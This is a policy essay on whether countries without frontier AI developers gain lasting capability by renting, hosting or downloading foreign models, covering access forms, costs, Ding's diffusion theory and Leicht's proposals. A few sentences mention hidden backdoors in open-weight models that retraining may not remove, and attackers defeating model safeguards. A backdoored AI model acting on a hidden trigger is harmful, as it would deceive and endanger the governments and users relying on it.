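# Whether access to foreign frontier AI models gives a country lasting capability

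## Kinds of access and kinds of capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Firms and governments elsewhere rent a model over the internet, pay for a data centre to run one in, or download one that its maker has released. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries rely on foreign models in these ways for five years, and the country trains no frontier model of its own, it might end up with a workforce as good with AI as any in the world, at a small fraction of what a national model would have cost. Or it might end up with a large annual bill and nobody who could build, repair or replace the models it depends on. The outcome depends partly on what kind of access the country has and partly on what kind of capability it hopes to gain, and public debate tends to confuse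 the two.

A model's *weights* are the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make it up. *Training* is the long computation that sets those numbers, and *inference* is running the finished model to get answers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can do inference without the developer's help. *Compute* means the chips and data centres used for both training and inference. *Hosting* means running a model in a data centre on national soil, whoever owns the chips and the weights.

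### Who builds frontier models

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's leaders change more often. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating group of dozens, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the American laboratories are six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute.

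That ratio agrees with the customs records behind *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the two countries' joint share at 90 per cent, but bases this on a count of chip clusters from June 2025. On either measure, the rest of the world shares less than a fifth.

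When AI compute is counted by owner instead of location, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total on Epoch's median estimate.

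A handful of other countries train general-purpose models below the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found only seven countries with a model among the top 200: the United States and China, plus France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere are hard to classify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's frontier AI law, 10^26 computing operations in training. Outside estimates put both companies below it, so France and Canada count as *middle powers*, meaning states with real economic or technical weight but no frontier developer.

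### Five forms of access

The table runs from the form that gives the customer least control to the form that gives most.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who can switch it off | What local staff learn about the model's making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription or programming interface | The developer, abroad | The developer or its government, at once | Whatever the developer publishes |
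| Contracted foreign inference | The developer or a cloud company, abroad | The same parties, subject to the contract where the law allows | The same, plus how their own service behaves |
| Foreign-owned data centre on national soil | The foreign operator, on local machines | The operator, its government or the host government | How to run a data centre; nothing about training |
| Licensed closed weights on domestic machines | The customer or a local partner, under licence | Nobody from a distance, if the system is truly disconnected; the supplier can end updates | How to serve the model; nothing about training |
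| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | The weights, the design and any technical report; seldom the data |

A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that almost every state other than the two that produce frontier AI uses it through interfaces and cloud services. The customer can use the newest model on offer but does not possess any part of it.

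Larger customers sign contracts, often with a cloud company, that add promises about capacity, data and continuity. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read this as an admission that such an order could apply to them, which seems right. A contract with a supplier does not bind the supplier's government. When an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers who had bought them through the big cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else.

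Through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI helps some partners finance local data centres that can run its models, and it adapts its products to local languages. Even when the models run locally, the weights stay closed, and customers cannot inspect the underlying system or retrain it for themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the product as access to capability rather than ownership of it.

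A country also has incomplete control over foreign-run data centres on its own territory. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so these data centres fall under the jurisdiction of both the host state and the operator's home state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56 per cent. The data stop in 2024, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing power. Projects worth 36 per cent of the total had no identifiable operator, so the true American share could well be higher.

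Some suppliers will install their technology on machines that the customer or a local partner runs. The strictest version is a cloud with no link to the supplier's network, run by security-cleared local staff, mostly for defence and intelligence work. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. Even in a fully isolated cloud, the closed model stays the same until the supplier delivers another.

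With open weights, the country has its own copy of the model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would let companies and governments customise the model and run it on their own systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski call such releases a hedge that no producer government can switch off. Running such a model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, storing them takes 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips. The weights also come without a record of how the model was trained. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open models, points out that a developer can retrain an open-weight model until it passes every test of behaviour and still not know that all hidden backdoors are gone.

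To some extent, the kinds of access that give a country more control also offer weaker models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by six to seven months in offensive and defensive computer security. A country that moves from an interface to open weights gets a model that is some months behind but that nobody can withdraw.

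### Four levels of capability

*Use capability* is the ability to operate a model. Singapore, for example, ranked second in the world for AI adoption in Microsoft's report, at 58.6 per cent, although it does not develop frontier-level models.

*Adaptation capability* is the ability to test a model and modify it. The most common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen data, such as text in a national language. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that disclose their starting point built on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. A country can also test models it did not help build. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American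 models.

*Production capability* is the ability to train a comparable model. In South Korea, for example, a consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. It used 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 chips over some 73 days. Even at the chips' full rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second each, the training would have taken roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the Californian threshold. South Korea can plainly produce large models but has yet to produce one at the scale of the current frontier, so a claim that a country can train a "comparable" model should give the date of the models used for comparison. CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects of this below-frontier kind by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

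*Innovation capability* is the ability to advance the frontier. Anthropic showed it in 2026, when a preview of its most advanced model on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

The levels differ in price by orders of magnitude. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs a few million dollars, and that a permanent staff to test and operate models costs tens of millions a year. On present trends, a single large frontier training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A country does not have to move through the levels in order. The United States leads the world in innovation, yet Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) ranked it 24th in AI use, at 28.3 per cent of working-age people.

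### Why access delivers use and nothing further

Access can let a country use a model immediately because the developer has already done the hard part. But an official who types a question and reads the answer does not learn how to make the model. Even holding the weights helps less than one might expect, because they are the result of training and do not include the data the developer discarded, the runs that failed or the skill needed to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and that documents do not convey.

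The other levels therefore need domestic skills or resources as well as access. Adaptation needs the model's weights or the developer's permission, and people who can tell whether a modified model is better than the original. Singh and Sengupta (2025) stress in *Sovereign AI* that this work is ongoing. A model has to be audited continually because updates, user feedback and links to outside services keep changing its behaviour. Production needs chips and a team that has trained models before. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a better model with only interface access, but it also needs people who can already train models.

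Singh and Sengupta build the same idea into a small planning model. A government spends an amount *x* on each of four things: data, compute, models, and the fit of AI with local values. Spending buys capacity according to

capacity = 1 − e^(−*ax*),

which climbs from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns. The parameter *a* stands for how much each unit of money achieves, given the country's institutions and suppliers; a country with twice the *a* needs half the money for the same capacity. Control over models gets an extra term, θ*DC*, where *D* and *C* are the capacities in data and compute and θ is the strength of their joint effect. Openness to foreign technology, *O*, enters elsewhere. It brings a benefit of *g* ln(1 + *kO*) and a risk of *pO*, where *g*, *k* and *p* are constants, and it appears in none of the capacity formulas. A country that spends nothing at home scores zero on all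 four, however open it is.

This is an assumption, and much depends on it. Someone who favours relying on foreign models can reply that years of heavy use raise *a*, so that a country that later decides to build its own gets more for its money. Whether it does is an empirical question about *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise, take in and apply knowledge produced elsewhere.

### Three meanings of failing to last

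People who warn that borrowed capability will not last may have quite different events in mind.

If a company or its government cuts off the service, as happened in June 2026, a country that can reach the model only through an interface immediately loses its use capability. A country that has downloaded the weights and has machines to run them keeps the use capability it had.

The *lag*, the time by which a country's capability trails the frontier, may grow while supply continues. Suppliers may honour every contract but sell their best models abroad later and later, or local developers who were a year behind may fall three years behind. This can happen simply because a country adds no compute. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a country that keeps the same number of chips for two years ends with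 less than a tenth of its former share of world compute.

A country may lose skills it already has. If the engineers who trained a national model have no second one to train, some emigrate, some change careers and the rest get out of practice. This can happen even when access to foreign models is secure, and good, cheap access may be the reason nobody funds the second model.

The sections that follow test each of these separately, because proof that suppliers are reliable would not settle whether engineers forget.

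## The case for relying on foreign models

Many analysts argue that most countries do not need engineers who build AI models, and so lose nothing important when those engineers leave. In their view, a country keeps pace by getting access to the best foreign models and using them everywhere, from tax offices to shipyards, and should put its money and engineers into that work. They draw on a theory of how past technologies changed the balance of power, and on a practical judgement that middle powers can buy frontier AI on tolerable terms but cannot build it.

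### Why use may matter more than invention

The theory behind this case comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding studies *general-purpose technologies* such as steam power, electricity and computing, which keep improving, are useful in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. He argues that adopting them across many sectors drives long-run growth and decides which nations rise (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). The older *leading-sector theory* holds that a country rises by inventing first and then dominating a few new industries.

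The two theories imply different policies. If a technology matters most soon after its invention, a government should fund basic research and exceptional scientists. If the gains arrive over decades, as Ding thinks, it should train large numbers of ordinary engineers. In Britain's industrial revolution, productivity and output began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book. Ding calls the schools and courses that produce such engineers *skill infrastructure*. In the age of steam this meant mechanics' institutes with night lectures, and in the age of computers, computer science degrees.

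Ding's study of Japan bears most directly on whether a country must lead in making a technology to benefit from it. In the 1980s Japan excelled in consumer electronics, semiconductors and computer hardware, and leading-sector theory implied that it would overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding argues that American firms used computers across far more of the economy because the country had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists. Japan's service industries changed too little for computers to raise national productivity, while American productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding then tested whether software training and computerisation were also linked in a larger group of countries.

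Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, disagree about how much the Japanese case proves. The reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think it supports Ding strongly, because the rival theory predicted a change of leadership that never came. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was too small. On Kang's population figures, Japan would have needed about three times US income per head to match the size of the US economy. Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform, and notes that its economy grew by just under 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019.

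Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its income per head peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its output reached 71 per cent. Those figures must use different measures, because Japan had about half of America's population, so at 85 per cent of American income per head its economy would have been a little over 40 per cent as large. The 71 per cent probably reflects the strong yen of those years. Kang therefore has the stronger argument about size. But population cannot explain why Japanese income per head stopped gaining on America's, and Ding's account at least addresses that. Kang's point about reform also overlaps with Ding's, since a country that puts off economic reform will probably be slow to reorganise its banks and shops around computers. One country's history is not proof, but in Japan a lead in making computers was not enough to produce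 a lead in productivity.

Daniel Drezner, another of the reviewers, objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and the gains take so long to appear that politicians have little reason to wait for them. Because of this delay, a government that spread AI through its economy and saw no gain after five years could not tell whether it had chosen the wrong strategy or needed to wait longer.

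For a country that plans to import its AI, the most relevant objection comes from Wei and Solingen, who ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks of its own. Ding's reply does not address this. His cases concern great powers that mostly controlled the technology they were spreading. American industry widely used chemistry that Germany pioneered, but American firms built and ran their own plants, and Germany could not shut them down. So the theory supports the claim that a country can prosper without inventing a technology, but gives much less support to the claim that it can prosper while somebody else operates that technology.

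### Why middle powers should import

*Import Imperatives*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest practical case. It argues that middle powers need the best available models for three reasons. Firms with weaker AI may lose markets to rivals with stronger AI, much as trading firms now lose money to competitors whose computers are microseconds faster. Governments will need comparable tools to cope with a flood of AI-written regulatory filings, lawsuits and fake media. And attackers will get near-frontier models by stealing them, defeating their safeguards or downloading open ones, which will expose defenders with weaker systems.

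This goes further than Ding's theory. If national income depends on spreading a technology through ordinary firms over decades, a country whose models trail the frontier by a few months loses very little. Leicht's argument depends on contests in which a small lead decides the result, such as cyber defence. Many other uses of AI are not like this, including automating farm work and raising productivity in shipbuilding, which Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) recommends to countries such as Britain and Canada. A middle power may therefore need frontier models for only a fairly small set of tasks, many of them in security, but suppliers restrict access most for those same tasks. Australia waited two months for a preview of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for finding software flaws, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute at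 the University of Sydney.

Leicht next argues that middle powers cannot build such models themselves. Frontier development takes capital, energy, chips and skilled people, and then enough revenue to pay for the next round. Other countries trail the United States and China on all of these, and even their most ambitious plans would give them roughly the computing capacity that America had a year earlier. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* puts the AI infrastructure spending of leading American technology companies at more than US$650 billion in one year. Leicht also argues against some governments' hope that a new method will make all this computing power unnecessary, because the search for new methods also goes faster with more compute, and the big laboratories have already introduced several without losing their lead.

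The record so far fits this judgement. The United States Studies Centre lists France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland as countries that have invested heavily in domestic AI, and finds that none has produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. Their results show how hard it is to match those models with the sums these countries spent, but not what a much larger effort would achieve.

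### How national champions delay the decision

A middle power can still build good models below the frontier, as Mistral and Cohere do. Leicht calls these companies *fast followers*, developers that reproduce frontier advances some months later at lower cost, partly by distillation. He doubts their business will last. Suppose a follower always spends a tenth of what the leader spends. When the leader's spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, the follower's rises from $100 million to $1 billion. If most customers pay for the best model, the follower has to find the extra $900 million without a matching increase in sales.

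Leicht worries more about how such companies affect government decisions. A government that ignores AI will eventually get a shock and change course, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national model has a reason to wait. The developers report progress, and ministers, who would find it embarrassing to admit that the money was wasted, can respond to every new alarm by pointing to the project. By the time the money runs out, other countries may have taken the best supply deals.

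Protecting the national model can do further damage. Governments may burden foreign products with rules, or favor domestic ones by giving them tax advantages or requiring public bodies to buy them. Leicht cites the French government's videoconferencing system, which he says is so unreliable that civil servants give up on it and telephone each other. Requiring a whole economy to use second-rate AI would do far more harm. He would still give follower companies modest support, provided it does not discriminate against imports and nobody mistakes them for future frontier developers.

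The delay is a plausible danger, but Leicht supports it only with reasoning about political incentives and one anecdote, and gives no case in which a national model demonstrably delayed an import deal. The American government, meanwhile, is telling other countries that they need not choose between importing AI and building their own. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, invited them to adopt the best available technology now and build national champions alongside it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are already trying this, importing American infrastructure while building up the domestic companies Humain and G42.

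### Three supplier risks and their remedies

Leicht does not think current ways of buying AI are safe. Subscriptions and programming interfaces leave the terms to young companies that often change their prices and products. Open models depend on firms continuing to give away expensive work, and he thinks Chinese firms might stop once other countries rely on their models. He proposes long-term agreements between governments and developers. Each agreement would cover direct supply to the government and set guarantees for the private contracts that the country's firms sign. His nearest existing example is a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which had stalled by the time he wrote.

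He separates three risks, because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The mildest risk is that suppliers raise prices or stop offering the full-strength model. The remedy is competition. Data-centre contracts should let the customer run models from several developers, which means avoiding specialised chips that tie it to one. The customer should also own the software that connects models to its records and procedures, so that it can replace one model with another. Ito (2026), the chairman of the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, goes further in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* and expects the ability to evaluate and switch between many models to become an advantage in itself.

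The second risk is that suppliers ration access. Every answer uses computing power, and a supplier short of chips may keep them for its own training or for customers at home. A country cannot stockpile answers as it stockpiles oil. Contracts help less here, because a supplier can claim a shortage the contract did not cover. Leicht therefore recommends buying from data centre operators in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the country itself. Enough domestic compute to run essential services would protect a country better but would be expensive.

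The last risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht considers this an extreme step that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business abroad, but he accepts that no importer can rule it out. For defence and intelligence work, he recommends secure domestic data centres and contracts that allow the developer's models to run there. As a general fallback, he would have allied countries jointly support a fast follower such as Mistral.

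An importing country's protection against a cut-off depends on what it or its allies already have, and in Leicht's plan that includes production capability. Each importing country can do without its own only because an ally keeps that capability.

### How much work remains at home

Other supporters of reliance agree that a country should not try to build everything, but they leave it with different amounts of work.

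*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, gives the longest list of recommendations. It defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices while depending on others, and treats failure to use the best systems as one of the greatest threats to it. It recommends that governments secure frontier access, spread adoption, and pool national demand so that suppliers take them seriously. It also recommends that they insist on systems that work together, build smaller models suited to local needs, train staff, plan energy supply, and keep some domestic compute for services such as health care and national security. In effect, the paper calls for strong use capability and a good deal of adaptation capability.

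CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less prescriptive. It uses the term *partial sovereignty* for the mixed arrangements that countries already have. It advises policymakers to consider each layer separately, from energy and chips to models and applications, and does not set a minimum that every country should keep. It concludes that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. Singapore, for example, relies on American and Chinese technology but has built its own open models for Southeast Asian languages. India develops language models at home and runs much of its AI on American chips and clouds.

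The United States Studies Centre mainly recommends diplomacy. It wants Australia to press for priority access for trusted allies, or for a tiered system in which security agencies and vetted organisations get the strongest models. Australia's new AI Safety Institute would help test models so that Washington blocks only those shown to be dangerous. Public investment would go to critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data. The centre's later report, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, calls for permanent institutions to secure access and sets out the assets that give Australia bargaining power. This approach needs the least technical work at home but depends most heavily on one supplier's goodwill.

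In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They call this a generational effort and admit that basic questions remain open, including which arrangements could guarantee long-term access.

### What the position assumes

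A country that relies on foreign models can keep up only if supply continues, most of the value of AI goes to those who use it, and the country can become skilled at using AI without doing AI research. Critics reject all three assumptions, and later sections examine the evidence for each.

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues that American companies and their government have several reasons to restrict access to their models. Safety concerns lead companies to limit their strongest models to approved users, and fear of distillation gives them a commercial reason to do the same. Access is also useful in diplomacy. The American treasury secretary reportedly used a visit to Japan to tell its government that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) adds that the ability of foreigners to switch off a model becomes a vulnerability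 once AI runs public services.

Leicht has grown less confident in access deals. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the American export order of June 2026, still calls them the best available option but concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, which is less than the American companies are spending in one year.

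If Ding is right, there is considerable historical support for the claim about value. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* argues that value is spreading away from the models, down to energy, chips and data centres and up to applications and private data, where many more countries can compete. Critics reply that a country may use AI well and still send most of the gains abroad. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that 193 countries have no frontier developer to tax or regulate, and judges that they face the biggest risks to their welfare and security. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that by default such countries get all the risks of AI and few of the benefits. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* considers the most extreme case, in which AI lets the United States produce 99 per cent of world output, and still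 recommends helping America and bargaining for continued access.

Prices largely determine how suppliers and importers divide the gains, and a supplier can charge only for the advantage its model has over the next best. Open models trail the frontier by only a few months, so that advantage is small for most uses. If developers stopped releasing open models or the gap widened, the advantage would grow and importers would pay more for the same work.

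The assumption about skill has the least direct support. Ding's engineers needed to understand computers well enough to apply them, and his Japanese case suggests that such people matter more than inventors. But many of them learned from teachers and employers who worked on the technology itself, so the case cannot show that a country could have had the engineers without the inventors. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* ties the benefits of AI to investment in domestic science, and InnovationAus' *Scott Farquhar is wrong* compares a foreign model to a house foundation that the owner can neither inspect nor repair. Even Ito, who opposes national frontier models, argues that a government must be able to judge for itself which models are useful and what risks they carry, and cannot leave that to foreign companies. Judging this takes people who know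 how models fail, and it is uncertain how long a country can keep such people if none of them ever trains a model.

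## The case for keeping research at home

Advocates of keeping AI research at home differ widely over how much a country needs. The strong position is that a state needs its own frontier developer. The moderate position is that it needs only enough research to judge foreign models, adapt them and replace them if supply stops. Having a frontier developer costs roughly a thousand times as much and addresses a different fear, so evidence for one position often does not support the other.

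### Why some would settle only for ownership

Leicht's *The Moonshot* gives the fullest statement of the strong version of this case, though Leicht doubts it. The argument assumes that frontier systems are decisive, so that whoever owns the best one has an economic and military advantage that a slightly weaker system cannot offset. It also assumes that the supplier is unreliable. If both assumptions hold, a state without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and it should build its own whatever the cost.

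Leicht thinks people dispute only the two suppositions, not this logic. The June order is good evidence that the supplier is unreliable. Washington acted on a domestic worry about cybersecurity and, in Leicht's account, never seriously considered the effect on allies. A government that cuts off its allies by accident is in one way harder to bargain with than one that does it on purpose, because the allies have nothing to concede.

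There is less evidence that being at the frontier is decisive. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Leicht told Reed (2026) that a few months' lead in research may hardly matter while a new product takes two years to leave the factory. He forecasts that the lead will matter more as AI speeds up manufacturing, because the leader could then test each product and use the results in the next one before its rivals had started.

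A cheaper national model some months behind the frontier would keep hospitals and tax offices running during a temporary loss of access to foreign models. Leicht's argument against such a model considers only two cases. In the first, Washington locks the best models away, so followers can no longer distil them or even see what they can do, and a second-best model protects nobody. In the second, Washington keeps selling, and a country does better to import. But in June 2026 the models became unavailable, and the more widely used one came back after nineteen days.

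### What a frontier project would cost

Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that he trusts his estimate of $500 billion over four years only to the right order of magnitude. The items in the estimate add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, which need 5–6 gigawatts of power |
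| Political support | $80 billion | Help with energy prices, payments to regions that host data centres, dividends for people the project harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | Seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | Roughly half of the coalition's AI sector |
| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new data centres open |
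| Electricity | $13 billion | Power bills, grid improvements and new generation |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | American AI programmers for the first 18 months |

The chip figure assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American laboratory has scheduled. Leicht's project would serve fewer customers than that laboratory, but it would run more experiments, and the Americans will keep adding chips. The price looks reasonable, since Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion, which would make 5–6 gigawatts cost $200–240 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be an inexperienced builder in a crowded market.

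Most of the technical staff would have to come from the frontier laboratories. Researchers who change employers take working methods with them, which Leicht calls a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He thinks hiring may soon stop being a way to acquire these methods, because the laboratories increasingly isolate their teams from one another. The project would also have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares, and compensate recruits for the shares they give up.

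No single middle power could pay for all this. Leicht names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Governments would pay most of the early costs and own shares in a company run like a private laboratory. Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch.

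He offers the plan as instructions for governments with the will to carry it out, and as proof to everyone else that real ownership will not happen. Leicht, who still prefers access deals, told Reed that a group of rich democracies could afford the sum, but that probably no treasury would pay its share because the project has no clear way to earn the money back.

### A moving target and a hostile supplier

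Leicht's two-year timetable is a problem because the frontier will have moved by then. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, it would rise six- to twelvefold in two years. They think shortages of power, capital and data may slow this growth but not stop it. Leicht allows for some of this growth, and told Reed that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion. By that estimate, the price had already reached about $600 billion by December 2026.

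The project would also have to keep spending after it reached the frontier, because Leicht expects a new frontier model to stay competitive for about three months. The American companies pay for the next model out of sales, but the project would start with few customers beyond its own governments. Leicht suggests the coalition might have to keep subsidising the project and push its private firms to buy from it.

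The plan also depends on the United States, the supplier it is meant to escape, because American companies make its chips and the coding agents that would do much of the early work. Leicht doubts that a government worried enough to restrict models would let a foreign project buy the chips to copy them. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold what American chipmaking needs if Washington blocks the chip sales. Its main leverage would be the machines of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. He hopes Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would then lobby on the coalition's side.

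He calls this highly risky, and others are more doubtful. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that such leverage works only for a country that can endure American retaliation in trade and security as well. The blogger guywj notes in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has so far brought the Netherlands more American pressure, not less. The most serious difficulty for the strong version is that worse behavior by the supplier strengthens the argument for ownership but also makes ownership harder to achieve.

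### National models below the frontier

*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes national *foundation models*, large general-purpose models trained from scratch, as a fallback that is always available, but keeps access to American models as the priority. It can therefore look like a case for the strong version without being one. Its author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money, and the essay does not reverse that judgement about the frontier.

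The essay opens with the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel, because the country had no iron ore and limited demand at home, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in neighbouring Japan. The American Export-Import Bank then refused to lend to POSCO, the planned steel company. South Korea went ahead, and in 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The essay concludes that a country can create a comparative advantage through investment.

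POSCO's example is weaker evidence than it seems. The company is famous because it succeeded, and one success cannot show how often such bets fail. It also had twelve years to catch up, in an industry where the cost of competing did not triple every year. And it became the world's best producer, so its example supports a bolder plan more than it supports the one the essay proposes.

The rest of the case is that a country that needs a dependable model has to train its own. American closed models may become unavailable, and open models are not a safe substitute. Developers may stop releasing open models because a frontier model now costs billions. Alibaba kept the latest two models in its Qwen series closed, and Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly on safety grounds. Chinese open models may hide backdoors, which matters most in national security, where good models are also most valuable.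 American open models lag because companies do not release models that would compete with their own products.

Advocates propose a state-backed laboratory supported by domestic companies, as SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's national programme. It would release open models that local firms and security agencies could build on with private data. Training a model as good as last year's best costs roughly a seventh to a tenth as much as training this year's best, because frontier costs are rising and algorithms are improving. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months.

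But the laboratory's models have to be better than those its customers could download for free. If the government is willing to run Chinese models, they have to beat Kimi K3, which few national projects could do. They only have to beat the weaker American downloadable models if the government won't use Chinese ones for defence work. The case for training a national model is therefore strongest for a few sensitive uses and fairly weak for the rest of the economy.

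### Enough research to judge and replace

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states with little capability not to attempt frontier training, because it would take money from things that protect them better. They recommend a portfolio costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

| What the state controls | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws a model |
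| Data and governance | Authority over data, and legal power to audit the systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| National models | Fine-tuning of open-weight models for national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests of models, and people trained to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or absorb what it buys |

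Their fallback works only if the state prepares it beforehand. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because another government can close a download site as easily as an interface. According to reports in July 2026, the United States was considering limits on Chinese open models. The state also needs the machines to run the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. Operators should regularly practise switching critical work to the stored model, so that losing the foreign service weakens their work but does not stop it.

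Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly argues that middle powers need enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination, but should not seek self-sufficiency.

Woodward and Rogoyski admit that this leaves a gap in cyber defence. Defenders can sort logs, review code and decide which flaws to patch first without a frontier model, but attackers may have a better model than they do. Britain does most of this well. It has a respected testing institute and a new supercomputer, Isambard-AI, though a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. British users still lost access in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining weakness for a state like Britain is mainly diplomatic, as it still needs foreign access and has to decide what to give up for it.

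### The dispute over the price of access

Europeans have argued about this since *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) imagined the continent's decline through the eyes of a European Commission official. The story appeared on 11 June, one day before the export order (Caudron, 2026, *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*).

In the story, France and Germany respond to American dominance by funding a European frontier initiative and backing a rule that critical public services must run on European cloud and AI by 2032. Their best company stays about eighteen months behind the Americans and then falls further back. When hackers get a powerful open model in 2027, the agencies that switched to European suppliers earliest are the ones paying ransoms. In 2029 Washington rations AI by country and roughly halves Europe's supply. Two years later it demands control of ASML and threatens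 to cut Europe off completely.

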